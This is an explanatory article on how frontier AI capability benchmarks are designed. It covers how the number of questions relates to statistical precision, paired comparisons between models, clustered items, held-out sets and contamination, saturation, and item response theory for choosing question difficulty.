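# Benchmark design for frontier AI models: question count, difficulty and held-out questions

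## What a capability benchmark is and the choices its makers face

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, that researchers give an AI model to find out what it can do. Graders score each item separately, usually as right or wrong, and the model's result is the average. Because every model gets the same items, researchers can compare models with each other and over time. Benchmark makers must decide how many items to include, how hard to make them and how many to keep secret, and each decision limits the other two.

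Six benchmarks recur in the research on these decisions:

- MMLU (Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, according to Codesota's *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page on a site that tracks benchmarks. Frontier models, the most capable ones at a given date, passed 90% on it by 2024.
- GPQA Diamond consists of the 198 hardest questions from a larger graduate-level science test. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* puts experts with PhDs at 65% on it and skilled non-experts at 34%, even with the web at hand.
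- SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, and the model has to change the code so that a set of tests it cannot see will pass.
- Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 public questions in over a hundred subjects, most of them by professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees.
- FrontierMath is a set of 338 mathematics problems, a typical one of which costs a specialist several hours. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs the benchmark, has published twelve of them.
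- ARC-AGI is a series of puzzles that need no specialist knowledge. In the first two versions the test-taker works out a rule from a few pairs of grids and applies it to a new grid; in the third, which ARC Prize (2026) released in March, an AI agent has to discover the aim of a small game by playing it.

### Who uses the scores

Developers publish benchmark scores in the documents that accompany each new model. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found 190 different benchmarks in 61 such documents from major developers, dated January 2022 to November 2025. Ranking sites condense many of these results into one number for companies choosing which model to buy or deploy.

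Developers also use the scores in their safety frameworks, the rules by which they decide how dangerous a model is and what precautions it needs. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the ability to complete software tasks unaided as a key component of the "Medium" level of autonomy risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. As examples of government use, Akhtar and Reuel (2026), in their slides for *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, cite Article 51 of the EU AI Act, which concerns the classification of general-purpose models as a systemic risk, and Inspect, the testing software of the UK's AI Security Institute. They warn that officials often cannot update a fixed list of benchmarks as fast as the benchmarks become outdated.

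These users are harmed by different errors. A buyer loses money if a score is too high, but for a safety framework a score that is too low is worse, because a dangerous ability may go unnoticed. OpenAI was concerned about scores that were too low when it made SWE-bench Verified, because faults in the original SWE-bench could make models look less capable than they were.

### From a question to a score

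One published question in Humanity's Last Exam is about hummingbirds. They have a small paired bone embedded in the tissue that anchors a tail muscle, and the model has to say how many paired tendons this bone supports.

The contributor of such a question must supply its text, a reference answer, a detailed explanation of the solution, the subject, and their own name and institution, as the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) explain in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. The reference answer goes into the answer key, which graders use to mark a model's answers. The key is a single number for the hummingbird question and a set of software tests for a SWE-bench Verified item.

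The organisers then test each draft's difficulty by putting it to several frontier models, and reject it if the models answer correctly. A multiple-choice question passes if the models do worse on average than random guessing. Reviewers with graduate degrees in the field read each remaining question in two rounds, the first to help the contributor improve it and the second to decide whether to include it.

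Each model under test receives the question with a standard instruction to reason first and then state a final answer. A second AI model compares that answer with the key and accepts equivalent forms, such as a decimal in place of a fraction.

The usual measure is pass@1, the share of items that a model gets right at the first attempt. Testers who run each item several times average over all the attempts:

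pass@1 = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ) / k

Here k is the number of attempts, and each p is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one. A model that gives the right number of tendons in three out of five attempts scores 0.6 on that item.

A question's result may also count toward an index that combines several benchmarks. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, combines nine evaluations in version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index. One of them, HLE-Diamond, is a cleaned-up selection of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and has a weight of 10%, so a single question can move the index by 0.01 points out of 100. CritPt, one of the index's science tests, has the same weight but only 40 problems, so one problem can move the index by 0.25 points. A mistake in the CritPt answer key can therefore affect the index 25 times as much as one in HLE-Diamond, and readers can't see this difference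 from the index score alone.

On tasks with many steps, scores also depend on the harness, the software around a model that passes it the task, runs its actions and determines what it remembers from one step to the next. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the gain to letting GPT-5.6 Sol retain its earlier reasoning and compress a long history. The gap was wider a few weeks later, when GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the organisers' harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's, according to Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026). No plausible number of extra questions would have closed that gap, and a score on an agent task means little unless the harness is reported with it.

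### Public items, hidden items and leaks

Anyone can download the hummingbird question, so it belongs to the benchmark's public set. A held-out set, or private set, contains questions or answers that the benchmark's keepers withhold from model developers. The 326 unpublished FrontierMath problems are an imperfect example, because Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* discloses that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to a subset of it.

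Secrecy is mainly a defence against contamination, the presence of benchmark items, answers or close copies in a model's training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a case in which Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, reproduced details of the task description and the human-written fix, including the line numbers.

A model overfits to a benchmark when its gains on the benchmark's own items do not carry over to new items of the same kind. For example, it might score 80% on the public questions and 60% on fresh ones of equal difficulty. Leaked answers can produce such a gap, but so can heavy practice on similar puzzles. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) keep private tasks for official scoring partly because of a common complaint, described in *ARC Prize 2025*, that developers have a commercial motive to train to the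 test.

Held-out questions do not stay fully secret once testing starts, because most frontier models run on their developers' computers and benchmark makers must send the questions there. ARC-AGI-2 therefore has two secret sets of 120 tasks each. The semi-private set is used to test commercial models, so there is some risk that it will leak. The fully private set is used for the final scoring of competition entries.

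### Ceilings and saturation

A benchmark's ceiling is the highest score it allows in practice, and wrong answer keys often push it below 100%. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and found serious faults in about 82 of those (59.4%). If no model could pass those 82, the ceiling would be about 84%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%. A model that remembers the original fix may still exceed that ceiling, because it can satisfy even an unreasonable test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which was one of the first signs of contamination the company noticed. A rising score near the ceiling can therefore be a sign that the benchmark is contaminated.

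A benchmark is saturated when the best models score close to the maximum and their scores no longer show which is better. GPQA Diamond became saturated in 2026. On *GPQA Diamond*, an archived results page from Vals AI, another testing company, the top three models score 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%. First and third place are 0.75 percentage points apart, or about one and a half of the benchmark's 198 questions. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models.

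### Why the three choices conflict

Adding items reduces the chance error in a benchmark score. One lucky answer adds 2.5 percentage points on a 40-item benchmark but only 0.04 on one with 2,500 items. Harder items delay saturation, which matters because an item that every model passes doesn't help compare them. Hidden items are harder to train on. If items cost nothing to write and were always correct, the best benchmark would be very large, very hard and entirely hidden.

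Benchmark questions cost money to write. Humanity's Last Exam offered a prize pool of $500,000, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, as well as co-authorship of the paper. The prize money covered only writing the questions, not reviewing them. With a fixed budget, a benchmark's makers have to choose between many ordinary questions and a few exceptional ones.

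Removing the easy questions from an existing set makes it harder but also smaller. The version of CritPt in the Intelligence Index began as 70 problems. Artificial Analysis uses a subset that leaves out the 30 problems that seven frontier models had solved in all five attempts. The remaining 40 are, on average, better at separating strong models.

It is also easy to make mistakes when writing hard questions. Expert mathematicians wrote all the problems in FrontierMath, yet Epoch AI had found errors in 42% of them by the time it released a corrected version in June 2026. Few people can spot an error in the answer to such a problem, and they are mostly the same people who could write one. Difficulty checks can make this worse. If the answer key is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly gets no credit, so the faulty problem looks hard and passes the check.

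Outsiders could have caught some of these errors if they had been able to see the problems. Anyone can dispute an answer in a public set, and the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam invited such comments after release. The keepers of a held-out set have to find the mistakes themselves. Epoch AI found the FrontierMath errors through its own AI-assisted review. In a May 2026 notice on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page, it reported suspected fatal errors in about a third of the problems, somewhat below the final count of errors of all kinds. ARC Prize, the foundation behind ARC-AGI, has tried a compromise. In a post introducing its verified scores, it announced a panel of outside academics to oversee and audit its hidden-set testing. Such a panel can vouch for the procedure, but everyone else still has to trust the panel's judgement.

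Running a benchmark also costs money, especially when it tests agents. A multiple-choice question takes one reply, whereas an agent may take hundreds of steps on a single task. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,000. Even on the simpler grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, the cost depends heavily on method. Chollet and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro solved 31% at $0.81 per task, and 54% at $31 per task with a harness that made it refine its answers repeatedly. For 120 tasks, the totals would be roughly $100 and $3,700. To save money, testers use fewer tasks or fewer repeats, and both add chance error to the score.

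An expensive benchmark may also not stay difficult for long. When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, frontier models scored 0.26% and humans 100%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on the organisers' own harness. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning competition score on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

### The kinds of evidence

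Researchers have studied these choices in several ways, and their results are not equally reliable. Statistical theory gives the size of the chance error for a given number of questions. Measurement theory, which was developed around human exams, gives the difficulty at which a question best separates two test-takers. Both are only as reliable as their assumptions, and neither can detect errors in an answer key.

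Construction records describe what a benchmark's makers did, what they paid and how much they discarded. These are the makers' own accounts, and they seldom compare the benchmark with one built differently. Audits, in which experts recheck finished items, measure the error rate, but only for the items they cover. OpenAI's engineers audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks because an earlier model had failed to solve them reliably, so the 59.4% error rate they found does not apply to the other 362.

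Researchers can measure how much a leak raises scores by deliberately training one model on benchmark questions and comparing it with a model that never saw them. This isolates the leak's effect, but the result may not hold for a much larger model. With held-out questions, researchers can check commercial models directly by comparing their scores on the public and hidden sets. A higher public score can indicate overfitting, but it can also mean that the hidden questions are harder.

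Finally, some studies compare many benchmarks to find the features associated with a long useful life. These studies are the broadest but give the weakest evidence about causes, because benchmarks differ in many ways at once. For instance, Akhtar and Reuel found that multilingual benchmarks in their sample were younger than English-only ones, and that language made no significant difference to saturation after accounting for age.

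## Statistical theory: how many questions a benchmark needs

A model that answers 90% of one set of questions correctly would probably score a little higher or lower on another set of the same kind. Benchmark makers can use probability theory to calculate the typical size of that difference before running a model, and to work out how many questions they need to tell two models apart. They need thousands of questions to detect a small gap between models.

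### The standard error of a score

Suppose a model answers a randomly chosen item correctly with probability p. Its score on the item is 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p, so the mean is p. Variance, the usual measure of spread, is the average squared distance from the mean:

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The variances of independent items add up, so the total over n items has a variance of np(1 − p). Dividing the total by n to get an average divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The square root of that is the standard error (SE), the typical size of the chance error in the score:

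SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With many items, the chance errors follow a bell curve (the central limit theorem), and about 95% of them are smaller than 1.96 standard errors. A 95% interval therefore runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it. That is about 4 points either way for a score of 90% on 198 items (the size of GPQA Diamond), 12 points for 80% on 41 items, and 2 points for 50% on 2,500 items (the size of the public part of Humanity's Last Exam).

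The error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions. GPQA Diamond would need about 3,500 questions to reduce the margin of error to one percentage point for a model scoring 90%.

### Two sources of chance

The formula treats the questions as a random sample. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, makes this explicit by imagining a benchmark's questions as a random draw from an unlimited "super-population" of possible questions. Researchers want to know the model's average score over that whole population, and the benchmark score estimates it.

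Miller then splits the score on an item into two parts, s = x + ε. Here x is the average the model would reach if it answered the same item endlessly, and ε is the luck of one particular answer. If the model answers every item K times and the tester averages the results, only the second part shrinks:

SE² = (Var(x) + Var(ε)/K) / n

In Miller's illustration, the model's probability of answering an item correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items. Var(x), the variance from the choice of items, is then 1/12, and Var(ε), the variance from sampling answers, averages 1/6. Sampling two answers per item instead of one cuts the total variance by a third, and sampling four cuts it by half. The reduction can't exceed two thirds, because more answers per item don't reduce Var(x).

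Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, as a way to remove the luck with less computation. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so it is always right on a true/false question it would normally get right 60% of the time, and always wrong on one it would normally get right 40% of the time. This eliminates Var(ε), but in Miller's example it triples Var(x) from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total variance is the same as with a single answer at the normal temperature.

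### Comparing two models on the same items

Most readers of a benchmark want to know which of two models is better. If the models answered different items, the variances of their scores add up:

SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)²)

Models usually answer the same items, however, and tend to get the same ones wrong. A paired comparison computes the standard error from the difference between two models' scores on each item, so their shared difficulty cancels out. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language summary of Miller's paper, reports correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for frontier models' item scores on popular benchmarks. If two models' scores have the same variance, a correlation of 0.5 halves the variance of their difference.

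Miller uses two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought, to show how this can change a verdict. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems. Dreadnought leads by 3.1 points on HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, and by 2.7 points on MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Dreadnought leads on two of the three benchmarks, but only Galleon's lead on MATH is clearly more than chance. The paired 95% intervals for Galleon's score minus Dreadnought's are +1.2 to +3.8 on MATH, −7.2 to +1.0 on HumanEval and −6.1 to +0.7 on MGSM, and only the MATH interval excludes zero.

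Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, measured the gain on real data, 40 comparisons between models on a public ranking called the Open LLM Leaderboard. The unpaired formula asked for 2.15 times as many items as the paired one in the median case. (Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but the sample-size formula in Miller's paper is a paired one.)

### Working out the number of items

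Before building or running a benchmark, a researcher can choose the smallest gap worth detecting, δ, and calculate how many items it takes. Two error rates enter the calculation. The usual choice is a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none, and a statistical power of 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. These correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors on the bell curve, and Miller's formula becomes

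n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ² ≈ 7.85 × V / δ²

V is the variance of the difference between the two models' scores on a single item. It equals the variance of x(A) − x(B), which Miller calls ω², plus, for each model, the variance due to randomness in its answers divided by its number of answers per item.

In Miller's worked example the gap is 3 points, ω² is 1/9 and there is no answer luck at all, because the tester reads the probability of the correct answer directly from the model. The result is

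n = 7.85 × (1/9) / 0.03² ≈ 969

and from this comes Miller's advice that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions.

Miller's example uses a variance of 1/9, but its assumptions of evenly spread difficulty and a correlation of 0.5 between the models give 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12. Correcting this error reduces the number of items needed to about 730. The example also assumes that scores are unaffected by chance variation in a model's answers to the same item. This assumption matters far more, because when a model reasons at length before answering, the tester cannot read off a single probability that it will answer correctly. The corrected example needs about 3,600 items with one answer per item from each model, or about 1,000 with ten. The advice is therefore reasonably sound for a 3-point gap if the tester collects ten answers per item from each model.

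A second example uses one right-or-wrong answer per item. Two models score near 50% and the true gap is again 3 points. If the tester treats the scores as independent, each contributes a variance of about 0.25, so V is 0.5 and the formula gives about 4,400 items. Now suppose the tester pairs the answers and the models disagree on 20% of the items, with only the stronger model right on 11.5% and only the weaker one right on 8.5%. The difference is +1 or −1 on those items and 0 on all others, so

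V = 0.20 − 0.03² ≈ 0.199

and about 1,700 items are enough. The saving comes entirely from the low rate of disagreement; two unrelated models at 50% would disagree on half the items. Even so, detecting a 1-point gap at the same rate of disagreement would take nearly 16,000 items.

### When to buy more answers and when to buy more items

Miller's formula shows how the two sources of chance combine, but not how large they are in practice. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) measured them by comparing all pairs of models on many benchmarks, using millions of item-level results. Wang calls chance variation in a model's answers "prediction noise" and chance variation in the selection of items "data noise".

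In paired comparisons, prediction noise was usually larger than data noise. On MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, the models answered each problem about a thousand times, and the standard error from prediction noise was around twice that from data noise. This fits the fact that models with similar overall scores also do similarly on individual problems. Pairing therefore removes most of the variation due to difficulty but leaves the randomness of the answers.

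Averaging over repeated answers therefore pays off most in combination with pairing. For typical pairs of models on HumanEval, Wang gives these figures:

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Gap needed for significance at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer | 6 points | 12 points |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

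The ratio of prediction variance to data variance limits this gain. On MATH500, prediction variance is four times data variance. If data variance is one unit, total variance is five units with one answer per item and two with four answers, and it approaches one as the number of answers grows. Repeated answers can therefore cut variance by at most a factor of five, as much as having five times as many items would. Four answers per item achieve most of that reduction, and going beyond the limit requires new items.

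For the same number of model answers, new items always beat repeats, since they reduce both kinds of noise. Repeats make sense when items are scarce, as when each one takes a specialist days of work, but they help less when data noise dominates. Wang found that data noise dominated on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, when models ran at a low temperature. The total noise was about the same as at a higher temperature, as Miller's argument would suggest.

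Wang's most favourable case for repeating questions probably doesn't apply to comparisons between rival companies' models. In that case, data noise on SWE-bench Verified was only about a sixth of prediction noise, but the two models compared came from training runs that began from the same model, so they would be expected to find the same tasks hard. For the public SWE-bench ranking, Wang had only one answer per task and could estimate the total noise but not its two parts.

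With one answer per item, that total, V, was roughly p(1 − p) for pairs of models with similar scores, so readers can use this formula to check published results quickly. The top three models on GPQA Diamond were 0.75 points apart at about 95%, so V is about 0.0475. Detecting a 0.75-point gap with 80% power and one answer per item would take about 6,600 questions, more than thirty times as many as the benchmark has.

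Agents' tasks involve many steps, which gives chance more opportunities to affect the score. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks from three models, each with two harnesses. A single run's score could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked, and the standard deviation between runs exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports the power analysis from this work, which found that detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36.

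The formula reproduces both numbers if the only noise is a 1.5-point spread between runs. So 36 runs can establish a 1-point gain on these 500 tasks, but they can't show whether the gain would appear on 500 others, because every run used the same tasks.

### Small benchmarks

The bell curve is an approximation that improves as the number of questions, n, grows. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should not rely on it for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items. For example, if a model gets all 40 items right, its estimated standard error is √(1 × 0 / 40) = 0, which would imply no uncertainty in its score. If it gets 38 right, the approximation gives an interval from 88% to 102%.

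Bowyer and colleagues simulated benchmarks with known true accuracies to see how often ordinary intervals go wrong. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1, generated 200 sets of results for each, at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items, and counted how often each type of interval contained the true accuracy. On the small sets, normal intervals contained it much less often than they should have, as did intervals from the bootstrap, a method that estimates chance error by repeatedly resampling the observed results. The same happened in simulated comparisons between two models.

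They recommend two replacements for a single model's score. The Wilson interval includes every true accuracy p that would make the observed score unsurprising, using the standard error at p and not at the observed score. If p̂ is the observed score and z is 1.96, its limits are

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The other is a Bayesian interval. The tester starts by treating all accuracies as equally plausible, then updates on the results. After S correct answers to n questions, the updated distribution of the accuracy is Beta(1 + S, 1 + n − S), and the interval is its middle 95%. For 40 correct out of 40, the Wilson interval runs from 91% to 100% and the Bayesian one from 91% to 99.9%. For 38 out of 40, the Wilson interval runs from 83% to 99%.

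The normal interval is most misleading on tests with a few dozen items and scores near 0% or 100%. For a score of 90% on 198 items, the normal interval is 85.8% to 94.2% and the Wilson interval is 85.0% to 93.4%, a shift of less than a point. Wang accepts the objection but adds that with 100 items the errors are significant only in the tails, that is, for claims of very high confidence.

Most of Miller's method still holds. The split between two sources of chance, the gain from pairing and the penalty for related items are facts about variances, so they hold for any number of items. The tester needs the normal approximation only to turn a standard error into a confidence interval or a significance test. Bowyer and colleagues agree that methods based on this approximation usually suffice when their assumptions hold, but argue that the alternatives are just as easy to use and no worse on large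 benchmarks. The sample-size formula is also fairly safe, because for gaps of a few points it gives sample sizes of hundreds or thousands of items, where the approximation is good. Kotawala checked this on three pairs of real models by drawing 1,000 random samples of the prescribed size, and the paired test detected the difference in 80% of them, give or take 3 points.

### Diminishing returns from similar items

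The calculations so far assume that the items are independent. In many benchmarks they come in groups, such as several questions about one text, and a model that misunderstands the text will probably miss several of them. The clustered standard error, which Miller borrows from the social sciences, accounts for this. For every pair of items in the same group, it adds to the variance the product of their scores' differences from the average. If a model tends to get the items in a group right or wrong together, these products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

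Miller computed the clustered standard error for real models on three benchmarks. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, it was 3.05 times the ordinary standard error. Because standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, those 9,622 questions provide about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM the factor was 1.88, so its 2,500 translated questions are equivalent to about 700 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test with only three or four questions per passage, the factor was 1.10.

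A simple formula predicts the loss. With m items in each group and a correlation of ρ between items in the same group, the variance grows by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested the effect of related questions using GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of a school mathematics problem from one template. A small mathematics model answered sets of 100 problems. Its score had a standard deviation across sets of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. The correlation within a template was 0.74, so the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.7, and the 100 problems give about as much precision as 13 independent ones. More variants would hardly help, because even an unlimited number from the same 10 templates would be equivalent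 to fewer than 14 independent problems. The ordinary 95% interval ignores this correlation, and on the 10-template sets it contained the true score only 51% of the time.

Tasks from the same software project resemble each other much less. SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 tasks from 12 projects, and Qiu uses earlier entries to its public ranking to estimate a correlation of about 0.037 between tasks from the same project. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects gave only about as much precision as 26 tasks chosen at random from the whole benchmark. Three earlier entries were enough to predict such losses of precision for a typical new entry, so anyone planning a test on an established benchmark can estimate them for free.

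The clustered standard error is unreliable when there are very few groups, because it estimates the variation between groups from only those few. Qiu tried the equivalent bootstrap method on two projects with 20 tasks each, and its 95% intervals contained the true score only 53% of the time. Intervals that used the correlation from earlier results contained it about 94% of the time. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues with up to 300 items in 60 groups, only a Bayesian model of the groups was accurate at every size.

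Dependence also occurs where a benchmark has no obvious groups. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed results for more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard and report local dependence, meaning that results on some questions are related in ways the models' overall ability doesn't explain. An estimate of precision based only on the number of questions will therefore be somewhat too high, even when every question has a different source.

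### What the items are a sample of

Benchmark designers do not draw questions at random from a super-population. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam chose questions that frontier models had failed, and SWE-bench Verified uses projects that happened to be suitable. One can object that a score on a fixed set of questions describes performance on those questions only, and so has no sampling error.

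The objection is partly correct. Kotawala accepts that, without a wider population, the gap between two models on a given set of questions is a fixed quantity that needs no statistical test. Wang's examples are a driving theory test whose questions the authorities publish in advance, and important unsolved problems. A model's solution to a famous open problem counts even though the sample size is one. In such cases data noise is irrelevant, and the only remaining noise comes from randomness in the model's answers, which the tester can reduce as far as the budget allows.

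In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a summary, *New Report*, that distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the benchmark's exact questions, from generalized accuracy, its performance on the wider range of similar questions. NIST compared the two using results from 22 frontier models on benchmarks including GPQA Diamond. The intervals for generalized accuracy were wider, and some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The ordinary formula is valid for generalized accuracy but gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy.

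In *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, Wu, Nair and Candès (2026) estimate a model's score on a fixed set of questions from its answers to some of them. By choosing those questions well, they match the precision of random selection with up to five times fewer questions. This makes a large benchmark cheaper to run, but the estimate can't predict performance on other questions any better than the full benchmark score would.

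People who use scores to choose a model or assess its risks want to know how it will perform on tasks outside the benchmark, so the wider interval is more relevant to them. It still covers only part of their uncertainty, because it applies only to questions that the same makers would have produced by the same methods. If the makers favoured puzzles with short answers, adding a thousand more such puzzles would narrow the interval but would not help a hospital predict how well the model handles clinical notes.

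The choice of population also determines which items count as related. Someone who cares only about the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified can ignore how tasks are grouped by project, but for someone who wants to know about Python projects in general, the 12 are a small sample. In that case, with an average of about 42 tasks per project and a correlation of 0.037 between tasks in the same project, the design effect is at least 2.5, so the 500 tasks give no more information than about 200 independent ones.

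Kotawala found that among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a harder, 12,032-question successor to MMLU, four of the nine gaps between neighbours were too small to detect with 80% power with that many questions. Treating the 14 subjects as groups raised the number to six. Six is the right count if the subjects stand for a wider range of subjects, and four is better if they are the only ones of interest. Qiu found a similar effect on MATH500, where treating combinations of subject and difficulty as groups seemed to show strong dependence, but this disappeared once every sample had the same mix.

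### The theory applied to a current index

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the number of items and repeats for each of the nine tests in version 5.0.1 of its index. The table adds the margin of a 95% interval for a model that scores 50%, first with one answer per item and then with the actual number of repeats. The last column assumes, as Miller does, that difficulty is evenly spread.

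| Test | Weight in index | Items | Answers per item | Margin with one answer | Margin with repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CritPt, hard subset (physics research) | 10% | 40 | 5 | ±15.5 | ±10.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 10% | 66 | 3 | ±12.1 | ±9.0 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research workflows) | 15% | 70 | 3 | ±11.7 | ±8.7 |
| AA-Briefcase (office projects) | 15% | 91 | 1 | – | – |
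| GDP.pdf (long documents) | 5% | 100 | 5 | ±9.8 | ±6.7 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (software changes) | 15% | 132 | 3 | ±8.5 | ±6.4 |
| AutomationBench-AA (business software) | 5% | 657 | 1 | ±3.8 | ±3.8 |
| HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | 10% | 1,000 | 1 | ±3.1 | ±3.1 |
| AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge) | 15% | 3,000 | 1 | ±1.8 | ±1.8 |

AA-Briefcase has no margin because its result is a rating based largely on head-to-head comparisons, to which the formula doesn't apply. FrontierCode and AutomationBench award partial credit, so their true margins are probably somewhat smaller. The AA-Omniscience margin is for accuracy, which makes up 10 of the benchmark's 15 percentage points of weight.

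Artificial Analysis repeats the tests with few items and runs most of the larger ones once, as it should according to the theory. Even with repeats, the small tests are less precise than the large ones. CritPt would need about 470 problems, with five answers each, to match the precision of HLE-Diamond.

The index is more precise than most of its parts because independent errors partly cancel. The margins in the last column, excluding AA-Briefcase and the hallucination part of AA-Omniscience, combine to about 2.2 points either way on the index. The margin for the difference between two models with a correlation of 0.5 is about 2.6 points. About three quarters of the variance comes from CritPt and the two Terminal-Bench tests, which together have 176 items and 35% of the weight. HLE-Diamond and AA-Omniscience, with 4,000 questions, contribute less than 3%. Adding a hundred Terminal-Bench-Science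 tasks would make the index noticeably more precise, whereas doubling AA-Omniscience would make almost no difference.

On AA-Briefcase, these margins could be much wider, because its 91 tasks belong to only four business scenarios and tasks in the same scenario share source files. If tasks in the same scenario were as weakly related as tasks from one SWE-bench project, the 91 would give as much precision as about 50 independent tasks, but only as much as about five if they were as closely related as variants of one GSM-Symbolic template.

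## Measurement theory: how hard the questions should be

The formulas for chance error use the number of questions and the models' scores, but not how hard each question is for the models being compared. A question that both models will almost certainly get right, or both get wrong, does little to distinguish them. Designers of human exams use item response theory to work out which questions distinguish test-takers, and AI researchers have adopted it.

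### The curve for one question

Item response theory places the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers on one scale. Nobody can observe ability directly, so the theory links this hidden trait to observable answers, as Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* explains. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, use a common version called the two-parameter logistic model, in which the probability of a correct answer is

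P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. The difficulty is the ability at which P, the model's chance of success, is 50%. If a is 1, a model succeeds 73% of the time when its ability is one unit above the difficulty and 95% of the time when it is three units above. Its success rate is 27% at one unit below and 5% at three units below. If a is 2, a gap of three units has the same effect as a gap of six when a is 1.

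To fit the curves, researchers start from a table of right and wrong answers, with a row for each model and a column for each question. They then find the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make those answers most probable. To place a new model on the scale, they keep the question difficulties and discriminations fixed and find the ability θ that best fits the model's answers. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, since adding ten to every ability and difficulty doesn't change any prediction.

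If every model answers every question and all the questions discriminate equally well, ranking models by estimated ability gives the same order as counting their correct answers. The theory is more useful when models have answered different questions, or when a designer is choosing which questions to include.

### How much one answer is worth

Suppose a model's ability rises by a small amount d. Its probability of answering correctly rises by about aP(1 − P)d, because aP(1 − P) is the slope of the curve. The standard deviation of a single answer is √(P(1 − P)), as in the formula for the standard error. Dividing the slope by this standard deviation and squaring the result gives the question's information:

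I = a²P(1 − P)

Information adds up over questions, and the standard error of an ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total.

| Chance that the model solves the question | P(1 − P) | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 100% |
| 80% or 20% | 0.16 | 64% |
| 90% or 10% | 0.09 | 36% |
| 95% or 5% | 0.0475 | 19% |
| 99% or 1% | 0.0099 | 4% |

A question that a model solves 95% of the time carries about a fifth of the information of one it solves half the time, so testers need more than five of the easier questions to replace one of the harder ones. The chance error in a score is less than half as large at 95% as at 50%, but a given difference in ability produces a gap in points only a fifth as large, so the gap shrinks more than the error does.

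The three leading models score about 95% on GPQA Diamond, so its 198 questions provide at most as much information for comparing them as 38 questions of ideal difficulty with the same discrimination.

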